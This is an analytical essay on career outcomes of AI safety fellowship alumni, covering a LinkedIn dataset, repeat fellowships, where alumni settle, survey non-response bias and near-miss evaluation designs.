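Clay, a maths student at Bristol, built the dataset during a summer research project. It includes current participants as well as alumni. ERA, Pivotal, Talos and PIBBSS are European programmes, while MATS and GovAI run fellowships on both sides of the Atlantic. The other three are Apart Labs, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Tarbell.

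Clay does not give the year he did this work, but it was most likely 2025. He found 62 people from Talos, which had only 66 graduates when it was raising money for its 2025 budget. If he had done it in 2024, he would have had to find nearly all of them, but he believes he found only a third to a half of all alumni.

That estimate implies the nine fellowships had about 1,300 to 1,900 alumni in total. It fits the two programmes that are easiest to check. A reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni, so Clay's 218 would be 49% of them. ERA has had more than 200 fellows, so his 84 would be about 40%. Coverage of Talos was apparently much higher, at around three quarters of the 83 alumni it reported in November 2025.

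Clay mainly missed people who do not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. The same reader suggested that someone who has left the field may leave it out because they think the name means nothing to their new employer, while a senior safety researcher may have removed it to get fewer messages from strangers. The reader thought the first reason was more common, in which case the dataset overrepresents people who stayed in the field.

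### Four in five in AI safety

According to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, about 80% of fellowship alumni were working in AI safety, most of them for non-profits. Clay produced these figures quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. He expected them to be roughly right but called them "directional". The 80% falls between the figures that Talos (70%) and LASR (90%) report for their own alumni.

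Two readers were surprised that the figure was so high, and one asked how Clay had defined working in AI safety. He replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He defended the figure by noting that MATS had found a similar proportion among its own alumni. (*MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing independent alignment research.) But he agreed that it would be surprising if every fellowship kept as many people in the field as MATS did.

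The missing definition matters because the dataset must contain many borderline cases. A Tarbell alumnus who reports on AI companies for a newspaper, a civil servant who works on AI and copyright, or a doctoral student whose thesis is only partly about safety might count. If one profile in ten were borderline and Clay had counted them all, excluding them would lower the figure to 70%.

Including current participants could also raise the figure, because someone halfway through a fellowship is working on AI safety, usually at a non-profit, whatever they do next. Clay describes the 80% as a share of alumni but does not say whether he excluded current participants. People on a second fellowship would presumably count towards the 80% too.

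The alumni missing from the dataset could make a larger difference than either problem. Clay's figure would hold for all alumni only if 80% of the people he did not find also worked in AI safety, and nobody knows the rate among them. If the dataset covers half of all alumni and 60% of the other half work in the field, the true share would be 70%. If it covers only a third and 40% of the rest work in the field, the share would be 53%.

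One reader thought it was more important to know how many alumni work for frontier labs, which labs they work for, and how many of them are making AI more capable. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni, or around 30 people, work at frontier labs, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team. He did not break this down by company or say how many people were on the safety teams, so the total at frontier labs is unknown.

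Some of these 30 may do safety work, since a LinkedIn job title such as "research engineer" often doesn't show which team someone is on. If Clay counted all 30 as outside AI safety, they would make up almost a quarter of the roughly 130 people he put in that category. He has not published where the other hundred or so went.

### How many did a second fellowship

It takes much less judgement to tell whether someone did another fellowship, since it is either on their profile or not. Clay found that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

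| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
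| All | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The nine programme rows add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than the total of 647, because some people appear under more than one fellowship.

At the four European programmes, 42 of 244 people (17%) did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 36 of 421 (9%) at the other five. ERA, Talos and Pivotal are above the overall rate, and PIBBSS is slightly below it, perhaps because many of its fellows already have academic posts to return to. The numbers are small enough that three more alumni doing another fellowship would bring Pivotal level with Talos.

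The difference between ERA and MATS is harder to attribute to chance. Twice as many ERA fellows did another fellowship afterwards as had done one before, and at MATS it was the other way round. Clay concluded that ERA may be an earlier-stage programme whose fellows go on to the others. This surprised him because he considered ERA about as prestigious and competitive as most of them. A commenter who had applied to fellowships was less surprised, because they thought MATS and GovAI expected more experience than ERA, Pivotal and Talos did.

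Clay was also surprised that only 12.4% had done a fellowship before, and took this as a sign that most fellows come from outside the usual sequence of programmes. The evidence for this is weaker because, as he notes, people are much less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn, and those are usually the ones they do first. Someone who has finished MATS, for example, has little reason to keep a six-week student course on their profile.

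### Inefficiency or a slower career change

Clay regarded all nine fellowships as late-stage, with none much more senior than the rest. On that view, it "doesn't feel enormously efficient" for more than one in ten people to do another one afterwards. Places are also scarce, and each one given to someone who has already done another fellowship leaves one fewer for newcomers.

*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* makes a similar complaint. It lists "fellowship hopping", where some people go from one fellowship to the next instead of taking a job, among the leaks in the system. It adds that most of them are applying for jobs, which can be hard to get. If so, they take a second fellowship mostly because jobs are scarce, and refusing to admit them would not put them into work. The overview suggests that many would do better to learn something the fellowships don't teach.

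Other readers of Clay's results saw nothing wrong with the rate. One described a fellowship as money and mentoring for a career change, which might take some people three months and others six. On that view, someone who does ERA and then GovAI has made the change in two steps. Another had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared this to undergraduates doing several internships.

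The idea of two steps is more convincing if the second fellowship is more advanced than the first. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a common intuition of a "ladder of fellowships" from the most introductory to the most advanced, but describes this picture as incomplete. The contrast between ERA and MATS fits a ladder. Talos fits less well, because its fellows had done other fellowships before it about as often as after it.

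A third possibility is that people come back mainly for the money. One reader wondered how many repeat fellows needed funding more than mentoring and would have been better off with a grant to continue their own research. This would also be inefficient, but the remedy would be more grants.

Long strings of fellowships appear to be rare, at least among those that people list. 80 people did a fellowship before, 72 did one after and 139 did either, so 13 did both, or 2% of the dataset. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing what the 72 did next, which Clay's tables do not show. If most had a job within a few months of the second fellowship, the slower career change would be the better description.

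If Clay's rate for Talos applied to all 83 of its alumni, about 16 would have done another fellowship. That gives an idea of how many second fellowships Talos's 70% could include, though many of the 16 will have found work since.

### Which programmes share people

Clay also counted how many people had gone directly from one programme to another, in either direction.

| Programmes | People |
|---|---|
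| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
| GovAI and IAPS | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA | 7 |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |
| Apart and SPAR | 5 |
| GovAI and Pivotal | 4 |
| MATS and Talos | 4 |

MATS is the centre of the technical programmes and GovAI of the governance ones. Clay expected MATS to have strong links but didn't expect GovAI's to be equally strong, since it has only about half as many profiles. GovAI's four links in the table total 33, or 28 per 100 profiles, compared with 18 per 100 at MATS.

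ARENA does not say how many of its alumni have joined MATS, but Clay found seven people who did one directly after the other. The true number is probably higher, since his dataset misses about half of MATS's alumni and some people in it may have left ARENA off their profiles. His count of nine people who moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp is probably too low for the same reasons.

Clay also seems to have counted more than late-stage fellowships as "another fellowship", since the table includes AI Safety Camp, ARENA and SPAR, a research mentoring programme. The table shows 29 links between these three and MATS, and only 45 MATS fellows had done any other fellowship, so these programmes must account for many of the 45. Their organisers hope that participants will go on to MATS, so it would be odd to call that path inefficient. Clay's worry applies better to the 13 people who did both ERA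 and GovAI. Most of them probably did ERA first, given how many ERA fellows did something else afterwards.

The links do not quite match the counts for each fellowship. Six of the ten pairs, with 43 people in all, join two of Clay's nine fellowships. If all 43 appeared under both of their fellowships, the rows would add up to at least 43 more than the total, but they add up to only 18 more. The mismatch is clearest for IAPS, where nine people also did GovAI but the row shows only four who had done another fellowship. Clay seems to have listed many of these people under just one programme, so the repeat rates for some fellowships are probably a little too low.

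### What the tables leave out

Clay's published tables have no column for city or nationality, so they don't show whether an ERA fellow who went on to MATS moved from Cambridge to Berkeley or to London.

They also leave out how long ago each person finished, which affects the comparison between fellowships. Suppose a fifth of a programme's fellows eventually do another fellowship. If half its alumni finished last month and haven't had time to start one, only about a tenth of all its alumni will have done so. A programme that has grown quickly will therefore have a lower repeat rate than an older one of constant size, even if their fellows behave identically. This could explain part of the gap between MATS and ERA.

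The 80% figure has the same weakness, since recent alumni have had little time to leave. Clay lists questions his data could answer, including what share of alumni still work in AI safety one, two and three years after a fellowship, which fellowships lead to which labs, and how a person's degree affects their path. He thought these would be fairly simple to work out.

Because the dataset contains personal information, he decides each access request individually, and people from outside the major AI safety organisations have to explain what they want it for. He also offered to revisit the frontier lab estimate and said he might define AI safety work more rigorously. No one appears to have published a further analysis.

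## Whether alumni live in London, the Bay Area or elsewhere

No European programme appears to have published the share of its alumni who live in London or the Bay Area, but a few publish closely related data. ERA lists its alumni's employers, and between five and nine of the 27 alumni listed work for an organisation whose main base is in London. AI Safety Collab reported where its 2025 participants lived when they joined, but not where they went afterwards.

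The most useful evidence comes from MATS, a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. It reported where one cohort worked during a funded extension in 2024 and what half of that cohort were doing about five months later.

Data on MATS alumni is hard to apply to Europe because the programme recruits worldwide. In its call for summer 2026, MATS described roughly 50% of its fellows as international, presumably meaning from outside the US. Even an exact count of its alumni in London would therefore mix Europeans with Americans and Australians.

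### Where one cohort worked in 2024

MATS has two stages. In the main programme, which lasted ten weeks at the time, fellows start a research project with a mentor, and most have done so in Berkeley. They can then apply for an extension to finish the project. The extension that followed the winter 2023–24 programme ran from April to July 2024. Fifty people applied and MATS accepted 36, who worked in these places:

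| Place of work | Share of the cohort | People |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, London | 45% | 16 |
| FAR Labs, Berkeley | 11% | 4 |
| Remote | 45% | 16 |

The numbers of people follow from percentages that MATS seems to have rounded up. MATS wrote that most scholars come to London for the extension, but this was true only of the 20 who worked from an office.

The remote group was as large as the London one. Its members mostly cited visas or personal reasons, and some lived in the US but preferred not to work in Berkeley. MATS did not say how many were in each country. The share of the cohort in Europe could therefore have been anywhere from 44%, if every remote scholar was outside Europe, to more than 80%, if only a couple were. MATS was in regular contact with all 36 people at the time, so it could presumably have given a much more precise figure.

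Of the scholars who signed up for a desk at LISA in London, 58% worked there regularly, 25% came less often and 17% spent little or no time there. These percentages fit a group of 12, divided into seven, three and two. Those who spent little or no time there may have worked from home in London or been in another city.

The table shows where people worked on a temporary grant, which is weak evidence of where they settled. Four times as many people took a desk in London as in Berkeley, which is some evidence that they preferred London, but visas limited the choice for many of them.

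### Five months later

MATS followed up with the cohort in late 2024 and heard from 18 of the 36. Eleven of the 18 (61%) worked full-time on AI safety, four (22%) did some safety-related work and three (17%) had not found a job. MATS did not report where any of them lived.

A list of their employers would not have shown where most of them lived either. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and three were out of work, so half of the group had no employer. Four more were doing PhDs, and their universities would at least suggest a city. MATS counts only one person at a technical safety organisation in its summary, but later reports that about 17%, or three people, had found work at established organisations.

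Many respondents had probably not settled anywhere yet. Several said they were between positions or continuing independent research while looking for a permanent job. A researcher on a short grant might stay with family in Lisbon for six months and then move to San Francisco, so even if MATS had asked respondents where they lived, some answers from a single follow-up at five months could have been cities they were about to leave.

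MATS's alumni survey from early to mid-2024 covered older cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of its 72 respondents, 78% worked on alignment or control, but about 21 people did so independently, so a list of employers again wouldn't show where they live. Some of the sample answers MATS published mention a place. One person was at graduate school in Oxford, another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London, and a third had joined the LISA office because of MATS. MATS chose these answers as illustrations, so they don't show how common each place was.

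When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that it was researching each person's workplace separately. In the 2025 call for its ninth programme, MATS reported more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI and other organisations. It also said that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security.

MATS has since updated the percentage on its home page without saying how it calculated the figure. The version from earlier in 2026, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, gave 80% and a total of 527 participants. A later version, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gives 75% and 631 participants. The percentage may have dropped only because the newer figure includes more people who have just finished and are still looking for work. Both versions list employers without their cities.

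### Visas push in both directions

For people from outside the US, the choice between Berkeley and London depends partly on which country will let them in. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS provides J-1 exchange-visitor visas for the US but offers no visa support to people who choose London. A German fellow who needs visa help therefore has a reason to choose Berkeley. If the US refuses the visa, MATS can probably offer the fellow a place in its London office, provided they can enter the UK without its help.

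The listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* also describes London as a fallback for people who cannot get a US visa, and says most participants would be in Berkeley. Some of the fellows MATS counts in London may therefore have wanted to be in California. If US visas became easier to get, the number in London could fall without any change in what fellows think of the city.

Visa rules favoured London for the 2024 MATS extension, which lasted about four months. MATS said scholars could get a visa for up to six months of independent research in the UK, while the US typically limited visits by non-citizens to three months. MATS extensions now last six to twelve months, so all but the shortest would outlast such a UK visa. Anyone who came on one would also have to leave when it ended or find another legal basis for staying, which is another reason not to count the 16 people at LISA as Londoners.

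Some employers expect participants to arrange their own right to work. Anthropic said in an advertisement for its research fellowship that it could not sponsor visas and that fellows needed the right to work full-time in the UK, the US or Canada. A French engineer could have worked in London without a permit before Brexit, but an engineer with work rights only in the EU would now have to get one before joining. Anthropic has different rules for full-time employees, so the fellowship's terms don't show how easily a European could take a permanent job there.

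Some of the 2024 scholars worried about this too. Sixteen, most of whom had been working from LISA in London, answered a survey at the end of the extension. Five to eight of them (30% to 50%) raised concerns about visas or geography. They mentioned the difficulty of getting a US visa, the shortage of opportunities outside the Bay Area and, in places such as India, the lack of a local research community.

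### Mentors, offices and contacts

Apart from visa reasons, MATS says that fellows usually choose London to be in the same city as their mentor, though some prefer the UK to the US. Most mentors have evidently been elsewhere, since the summer 2026 listing mentions only a few in the UK. MATS could therefore increase the number of fellows in London considerably by recruiting more mentors in the UK.

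Shared offices also attract people. MATS described London as the largest AI safety hub outside the Bay Area and said that LISA let scholars stay with others from their cohort. The office hosted weekly talks by organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot. MATS also arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London offices, where scholars could pitch projects to safety researchers.

The follow-up gives little evidence that such contacts lead to jobs in London, though it is plausible that they do. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did so on a safety team. One person joined a lab in a technical role outside safety, but MATS does not say which lab or where. Another got a job at a safety organisation and thought they probably wouldn't have got it without MATS. This counts in the programme's favour but isn't evidence about London in particular.

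The Bay Area benefits from the same kind of contacts. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 63% of respondents said they had met a research collaborator through the programme, and one wrote that they could never have made the same connections outside Berkeley. Anthropic's fellows also have a workspace in Berkeley, run by a local organisation called Constellation. Someone who returns to Warsaw after three months in Berkeley may have most of their professional contacts nine time zones away.

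*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* describes the whole field as concentrated in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with "honorable mentions" for Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. None of the ten is in continental Europe. It focuses mainly on North America and may overlook Paris or Brussels, where CeSIA and most of the Talos hosts work. But if the list is roughly right, a technical researcher in most European countries would have to move abroad to join a large group of colleagues.

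The post argues for opening offices in more cities and considers objections that help explain why this is slow. A city needs people before an office there makes sense, but it is hard to build up a group without an office. Having everyone in a few places may also have benefits, in which case a new office could do harm by keeping people away from London or the Bay Area. Someone who accepts that objection would see a move from Prague to London as a success for a training programme.

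MATS now directs people to London less strongly than it did. An earlier version of its 2026 home page called the extension "London-based", but a later version dropped the phrase. MATS now encourages extension fellows to work in Berkeley, London or Washington, and lets them work remotely if their mentor agrees. MATS's *Summer 2025* is less specific, saying that fellows usually work from MATS offices or other approved locations. The 45% at LISA in 2024 is therefore a poor forecast for later cohorts, who have more choice of office and longer to settle in.

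### From employer to city

Outsiders usually have to guess where alumni live from their employers' names. This works for a small organisation with one office, but several of the employers that programmes mention most often, including GovAI and BlueDot, operate in more than one city. Google DeepMind has researchers in both London and California, and Anthropic accepts fellows with work rights in any of three countries.

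A wrong guess about where alumni at the large employers work could greatly change the estimated London share. Suppose that 200 MATS alumni worked at the organisations in the 2025 call, with 100 at the three frontier labs, 40 at organisations that only have staff in London and 60 elsewhere. The London share would be 20% if all 100 lab employees worked in America and 70% if they all worked in London. MATS has not published how many alumni work at each employer, so an outsider could not do this calculation with real figures.

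Remote work adds a smaller error, because someone employed by a Berkeley non-profit may live in Lisbon and visit twice a year. Another arises when an organisation's founders meet in one place and settle in another. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, attended MATS in 2022/23 and believes that Apollo would almost certainly not exist without it. Most MATS fellows have worked from Berkeley, but Apollo is in London, so a reader who knew only that a founder had attended MATS might well put them in the wrong country.

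LinkedIn profiles usually show a location as well as an employer, so Clay's dataset of 647 people could probably be extended to show where alumni live. The locations would be less reliable than the job titles, since people often forget to update them after a move. They would also be temporary for anyone still on an extension. The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks and the extension up to a year, so a fellow can still be on the programme well over a year after arriving in Berkeley.

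It would be easier for the programmes to ask participants where they lived when they applied and where they live a year after their funding ended. Those two questions would be enough. In AI Safety Collab's 2025 intake, 14% of participants already lived in London. If 14% of a programme's participants had lived in London before it and 30% lived there afterwards, at least half of those Londoners must have moved there.

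### How many would have moved anyway

A count of alumni in London would also need a baseline, such as the share of AI safety jobs located there. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical work. The technical estimate starts from a list of organisations, so adding the location of each office would give a rough share of the jobs in each city. If 40% of the jobs were in London, finding 40% of alumni there would suggest only that alumni go where the jobs are.

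The other comparison is with similar people who never took part, such as young machine-learning researchers from the same European countries. The nearest published rate comes from *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), which estimates how many scientists had left the US 5, 10 and 15 years after graduating there. It covers many fields and includes only graduates with at least five publications. A quarter is not a base rate for Europeans who move to London or California, because the paper measures departures from the US and participants in European programmes mostly trained elsewhere. Many participants are also still students, and the programmes are too recent for a 15-year follow-up.

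The study measures everyone at the same intervals, which would be worth copying because it would stop recent alumni from distorting the result, as they may in Clay's data. Its approach of linking people to their publications would work less well. Arb found that fewer than half of the 101 AI Safety Camp participants it traced had published anything on AI, so a minimum of five papers would exclude most alumni of such programmes.

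Publication records can also exaggerate how much people move. When the researchers restricted the study to graduates with at least 10 or 50 publications, the estimated emigration rates rose. They attribute this partly to papers linked to the wrong person, which are more likely to appear in longer publication records. A single wrong paper with a foreign address can make someone who stayed look like an emigrant.

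Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, has suggested that without programmes like his, junior researchers would apply for funding and move to a research hub anyway, hoping to find a mentor there. He was defending the value of the mentoring, but his view also implies that some MATS fellows would have moved to Berkeley without the programme, though with less help when they arrived.

This makes the direction of the effect uncertain for a European programme. Suppose a researcher from Madrid would have gone to Berkeley on an independent grant, but instead joins a fellowship at LISA and stays in London. The fellowship has kept her in Europe, but a survey of addresses would show only that she had left Spain. If she would otherwise have stayed in Madrid, the fellowship would have caused her to leave Spain, and the survey would show the same move.

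## What self-reported surveys can and cannot show

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 of the field's training programmes publish about their results. About half of the 17 are European programmes, among them ARENA, LASR Labs, ERA and Talos, and the others include MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. The auditor used AI tools to find the claims and then checked each figure against the programme's own page. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* gives these totals:

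| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

The first row matters most, because without a comparison group nobody can tell how much difference a programme made. The evidence released by the European programmes has this limitation. BlueDot's study of its 2022 course left out rejected applicants, and ARENA has never published its analysis of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

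Some of the audit's other claims are wrong or too strong. The auditor writes that every programme that mentions a counterfactual relies on participants' own reports, but Arb Research estimated the counterfactual for AI Safety Camp from publication records, and BlueDot compared people's applications with what they did later. At least three programmes arguably publish a response rate: ARENA's exit surveys cover everyone who finishes, Arb gave the number of replies for AI Safety Camp, and MATS gave the number for its own survey. The auditor also says that all 17 programmes reject a large majority of applicants, but BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 in 2022.

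The audit dates Chris Clay's LinkedIn dataset to January 2024, which is almost certainly too early given how many Talos alumni he found. The audit also lists 60 participants per MATS cohort, but MATS made about 120 offers for its summer programme (MATS, 2026).

The auditor noticed that the richest programmes seemed to publish the least. BlueDot has raised $35 million but gives no method for its 25% placement rate, while AI Safety Camp, which has a tiny budget, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. He added that MATS has more money than any of the others and tries to share a lot of data. The pattern depends on two or three cases because so few programmes publish anything detailed.

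### People who do not answer

MATS received 72 replies to its 2024 alumni survey, a response rate of 46%, which implies that it contacted about 157 people. Of those who replied, 56 (78%) worked on alignment or control. The survey does not show what the roughly 85 people who did not reply were doing.

| Assumed share of the 85 in the field | Share of all 157 in the field |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 40% | 57% |
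| 60% | 68% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

If *r* is the share of people who answered, *p* the share of respondents in the field and *q* the share of non-respondents in the field, the true figure is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Because *q* is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest possible figures differ by the share of people who did not reply, which was 54 percentage points for MATS.

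Arb's survey of AI Safety Camp alumni had 24 respondents out of about 249 participants. Seventeen of them worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Since the survey doesn't show what the other participants were doing, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 97%.

The extremes are very unlikely. The bottom of the MATS range is correct only if none of the 85 was working in the field. For AI Safety Camp, Arb separately traced 101 people. Nearly half had published on AI or AI safety, so 7% looks much too low, and a third had written nothing on either subject, so 97% looks much too high.

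The survey percentages are probably somewhat high. An analysis of a later MATS alumni survey with 123 replies treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Someone who left for an ordinary software job may see no point in filling in the form or feel awkward doing so.

A programme could narrow the range by looking up a random sample of the people who did not reply, which would take an afternoon. Suppose MATS had picked 20 of the 85 and found that 12 worked in AI safety. The 95% interval for the rate among all 85 would be about 39% to 78%, which would put the share of all 157 between 57% and 78% and cut the range from 54 points to 21. The sample has to be random, because looking up only the alumni whom staff remember would bring back the same bias.

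### The Royal Society's tracker

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, has tracked the people it funds much more thoroughly. The Careers Research & Advisory Centre (CRAC), a charity, ran two rounds of surveys, which it describes in *Royal Society Early-career Research Fellowships* (2025). In the first round, in 2017–18, about 82% of invited alumni replied (897 of just under 1,100). The Society had no working address for roughly 300 others, most of them from the early years, so the replies cover about 64% of all alumni.

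In the second round (2023–24), CRAC sent earlier respondents their old answers to review and update, along with some new or revised questions, and two thirds replied. Of 193 people who had finished a fellowship since the first round, 140 replied (73%). CRAC also wrote again to 280 people who had not responded the first time, and 105 of them answered. Following up is useful because people who reply only when asked again may resemble those who never reply.

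Of the recent alumni of the Society's largest scheme who responded, 96% worked in universities or public research. If their response rate was also about 73%, the true share was between 70% and 97%, a range half as wide as the one for MATS. Even so, CRAC believes its surveys under-represent people who left academia, because they are harder to trace, and recommends finding other ways to reach them.

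AI safety programmes would struggle to match these response rates. A Royal Society fellowship pays for up to eight years of research, and once paid for more, so its alumni owe the Society far more than an engineer owes a five-week bootcamp. But ARENA has only about 175 alumni to survey, and pre-filling a new form with their old answers takes little work.

A survey with a high response rate can still lack a comparison group. Three quarters of the alumni of the Society's largest scheme have become professors or reached more senior posts. But the Society had picked them as likely research leaders, and CRAC surveyed none of the applicants the Society had turned down.

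### What counts, and when

LASR's 90% and Talos's 70% would be hard to interpret even if every alumnus had answered, because neither programme defines precisely what it counts. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* gives no percentages. It reports 74 participants in the year's fellowships and names three destinations for alumni of its programmes, including the US Senate, but doesn't give the number of alumni at any of them.

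Questions about the counterfactual have the same problem. Kidd cites the MATS survey's finding that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme (this is separate from the 78% working in the field). Suppose "probably" means a 75% chance and "possibly" means 25%. If the 78% split equally between the two answers, about 39 of every 100 publications would not have happened without MATS. If 60 of the 78 said "possibly", the number falls to about 29. MATS could settle this by publishing the two answers separately.

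People can also be sincerely wrong about what helped them. An article on NextBillion, a site about business and development, describes an advice service that farmers seemed to value when surveyed, but a randomised trial found that it had failed in its main aim of teaching them better agricultural practices. Alumni of a fellowship can reliably report whether they have a job, but they are much less reliable on what their lives would have been like without the fellowship.

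The date of the survey also affects the result. The *ARENA 6.0 impact report* records people's plans on the last day, whereas MATS has followed up a cohort after five months and BlueDot waited about two years. Kidd says that the best outcomes at MATS, such as new organisations and senior posts, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. A last-day survey misses those outcomes, but it also cannot show who later gives up. A programme could therefore get a more flattering figure by choosing when to ask. CRAC reports results by the period in which people finished, which avoids mixing a 60-year-old professor with someone whose fellowship ended last year.

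### People already on their way

Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in the topic, so the organisers can never know which of the participants' later steps resulted from the course.

The auditor's strongest evidence that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people, instead of how much it helps them, is that 30% of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor infers that people that motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. This goes a bit too far, because the alumni were still imagining a place at MATS, with a mentor and an office. They did not need the money, but some of them might have got nowhere without the other support.

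A programme's effect also depends on what else its participants could have done. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Google DeepMind Research Ready Formative Evaluation* (2026) examines a scheme that introduces students to AI research, and concludes that few other schemes offered anything similar to students who did not take part. Most AI safety fellowships in England, by contrast, do have similar alternatives. Someone whom ERA rejects can apply to Pivotal, LASR or MATS, so the field would probably lose far fewer people if one of these four programmes closed than if all of them did.

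### Posts that someone else would have filled

A commenter asked whether Talos alumni do better work than the people who would otherwise have been hired. The same question applies to every programme. Suppose a programme reports 100 alumni in AI safety jobs. If 60 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the programme changed 40 careers. If the employers had an equally good runner-up for 30 of those 40 posts, it improved the staffing of only ten. These numbers are invented, and no programme in the audit has published data showing how many posts had an equally good runner-up.

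The runner-up might also take another AI safety job and displace someone there, and so on. The field grows if this chain ends with someone filling a post that would have stayed empty, but not if the last person displaced leaves for other work.

How often posts stay empty is disputed. The audit cites a review of talent constraints by Weronika Żurek, who found the field short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Żurek also estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026. The field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Even if it grows very fast and many fellows are part-time, it is hard to see where most of them would find jobs.

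By contrast, an Open Philanthropy employee writes in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (August 2025) that important institutions compete ruthlessly for a small pool of qualified people, and that the return on training programmes is surprisingly high. Both views could be right if employers want people with several years' experience and most fellows have only a few months. Employers' hiring habits may be part of the problem. A commenter under *New talent is coming to AI safety* complains that many employers ask for start-up experience even though people can learn the same skills elsewhere.

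Employers are the people to ask. The auditor suggests asking them, at the point of hiring, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers advertise them again would also help. 80,000 Hours has come closest, by reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired a candidate whom 80,000 Hours had suggested and whom the organisation was not otherwise considering. Those cases do not show how good the next candidate would have been.

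One commenter pointed out that a fellowship can be useful to employers even if it changes nobody's career, because it has already sifted hundreds of applications and employers can start their search with its list of alumni. A placement rate does not measure this benefit.

### Comparing people near the threshold

The audit proposes comparing the people a programme only just accepted with those it only just turned down. It would work roughly like this:

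1. Before looking at any outcomes, the programme defines success and publishes the definition. The auditor suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Staff retrieve each applicant's score and the decision from old application records.
3. Someone who does not know which applicants got in looks them all up on LinkedIn and in publication lists, using the same rules for everyone.
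4. An analyst compares outcomes on either side of the admission threshold.

The last step is usually a regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. The share of applicants who later work in AI safety should rise gradually with the score, because stronger applicants do better with or without help, and it should not jump at 70 unless the programme has an effect. If the share is 45% just below the line and 60% just above it, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. With outcome *Y* and score *S*, the estimate is the expected value of *Y* as *S* approaches 70 from above, minus the expected value as *S* approaches 70 from below.

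This relies on scores being so imprecise that a difference of a point or two is mostly luck, and they seem to be. The audit cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who later did best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". At MATS, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts analysed.

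Small cohorts are the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 60%, a simple comparison needs about 170 people on each side, and a regression discontinuity needs more. If each cohort supplies ten people close to the threshold on each side, reaching 170 takes 17 cohorts. Detecting a jump from 45% to 75% would take only about 38 people on each side, or four cohorts, but few training programmes are likely to have an effect that large. The auditor therefore wants several programmes to pool their data, measuring each applicant's distance from the threshold of the programme they applied to. The result would apply to fellowships in general and would be little help in judging any one of them. If a small study found no effect, that would not show that the programmes fail, because the study would be too small to tell.

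MATS would need a different comparison because its mentors make the final choice. Its staff used a score to pick about 600 of roughly 2,200 applicants for the last stage in summer 2026, but mentors hardly ever chose anyone from the bottom of that group, so almost no one just above or just below the cutoff got in. The roughly 63 people on the waiting list would be a better match for those who got in.

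According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for that summer had applied before. Some applicants who narrowly miss a place will therefore join the same programme a year later, and others will join a rival. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of attending a programme compared with attending none.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt published a near-miss study of this kind in *PNAS* in 2018. They looked at Dutch research grants for recent PhD graduates. Over the next eight years, those who had narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further research funding as those who had narrowly missed one, a difference of about €180,000. They found no sign that the winners did better because of what they had achieved with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because those who missed out applied for other grants less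 often.

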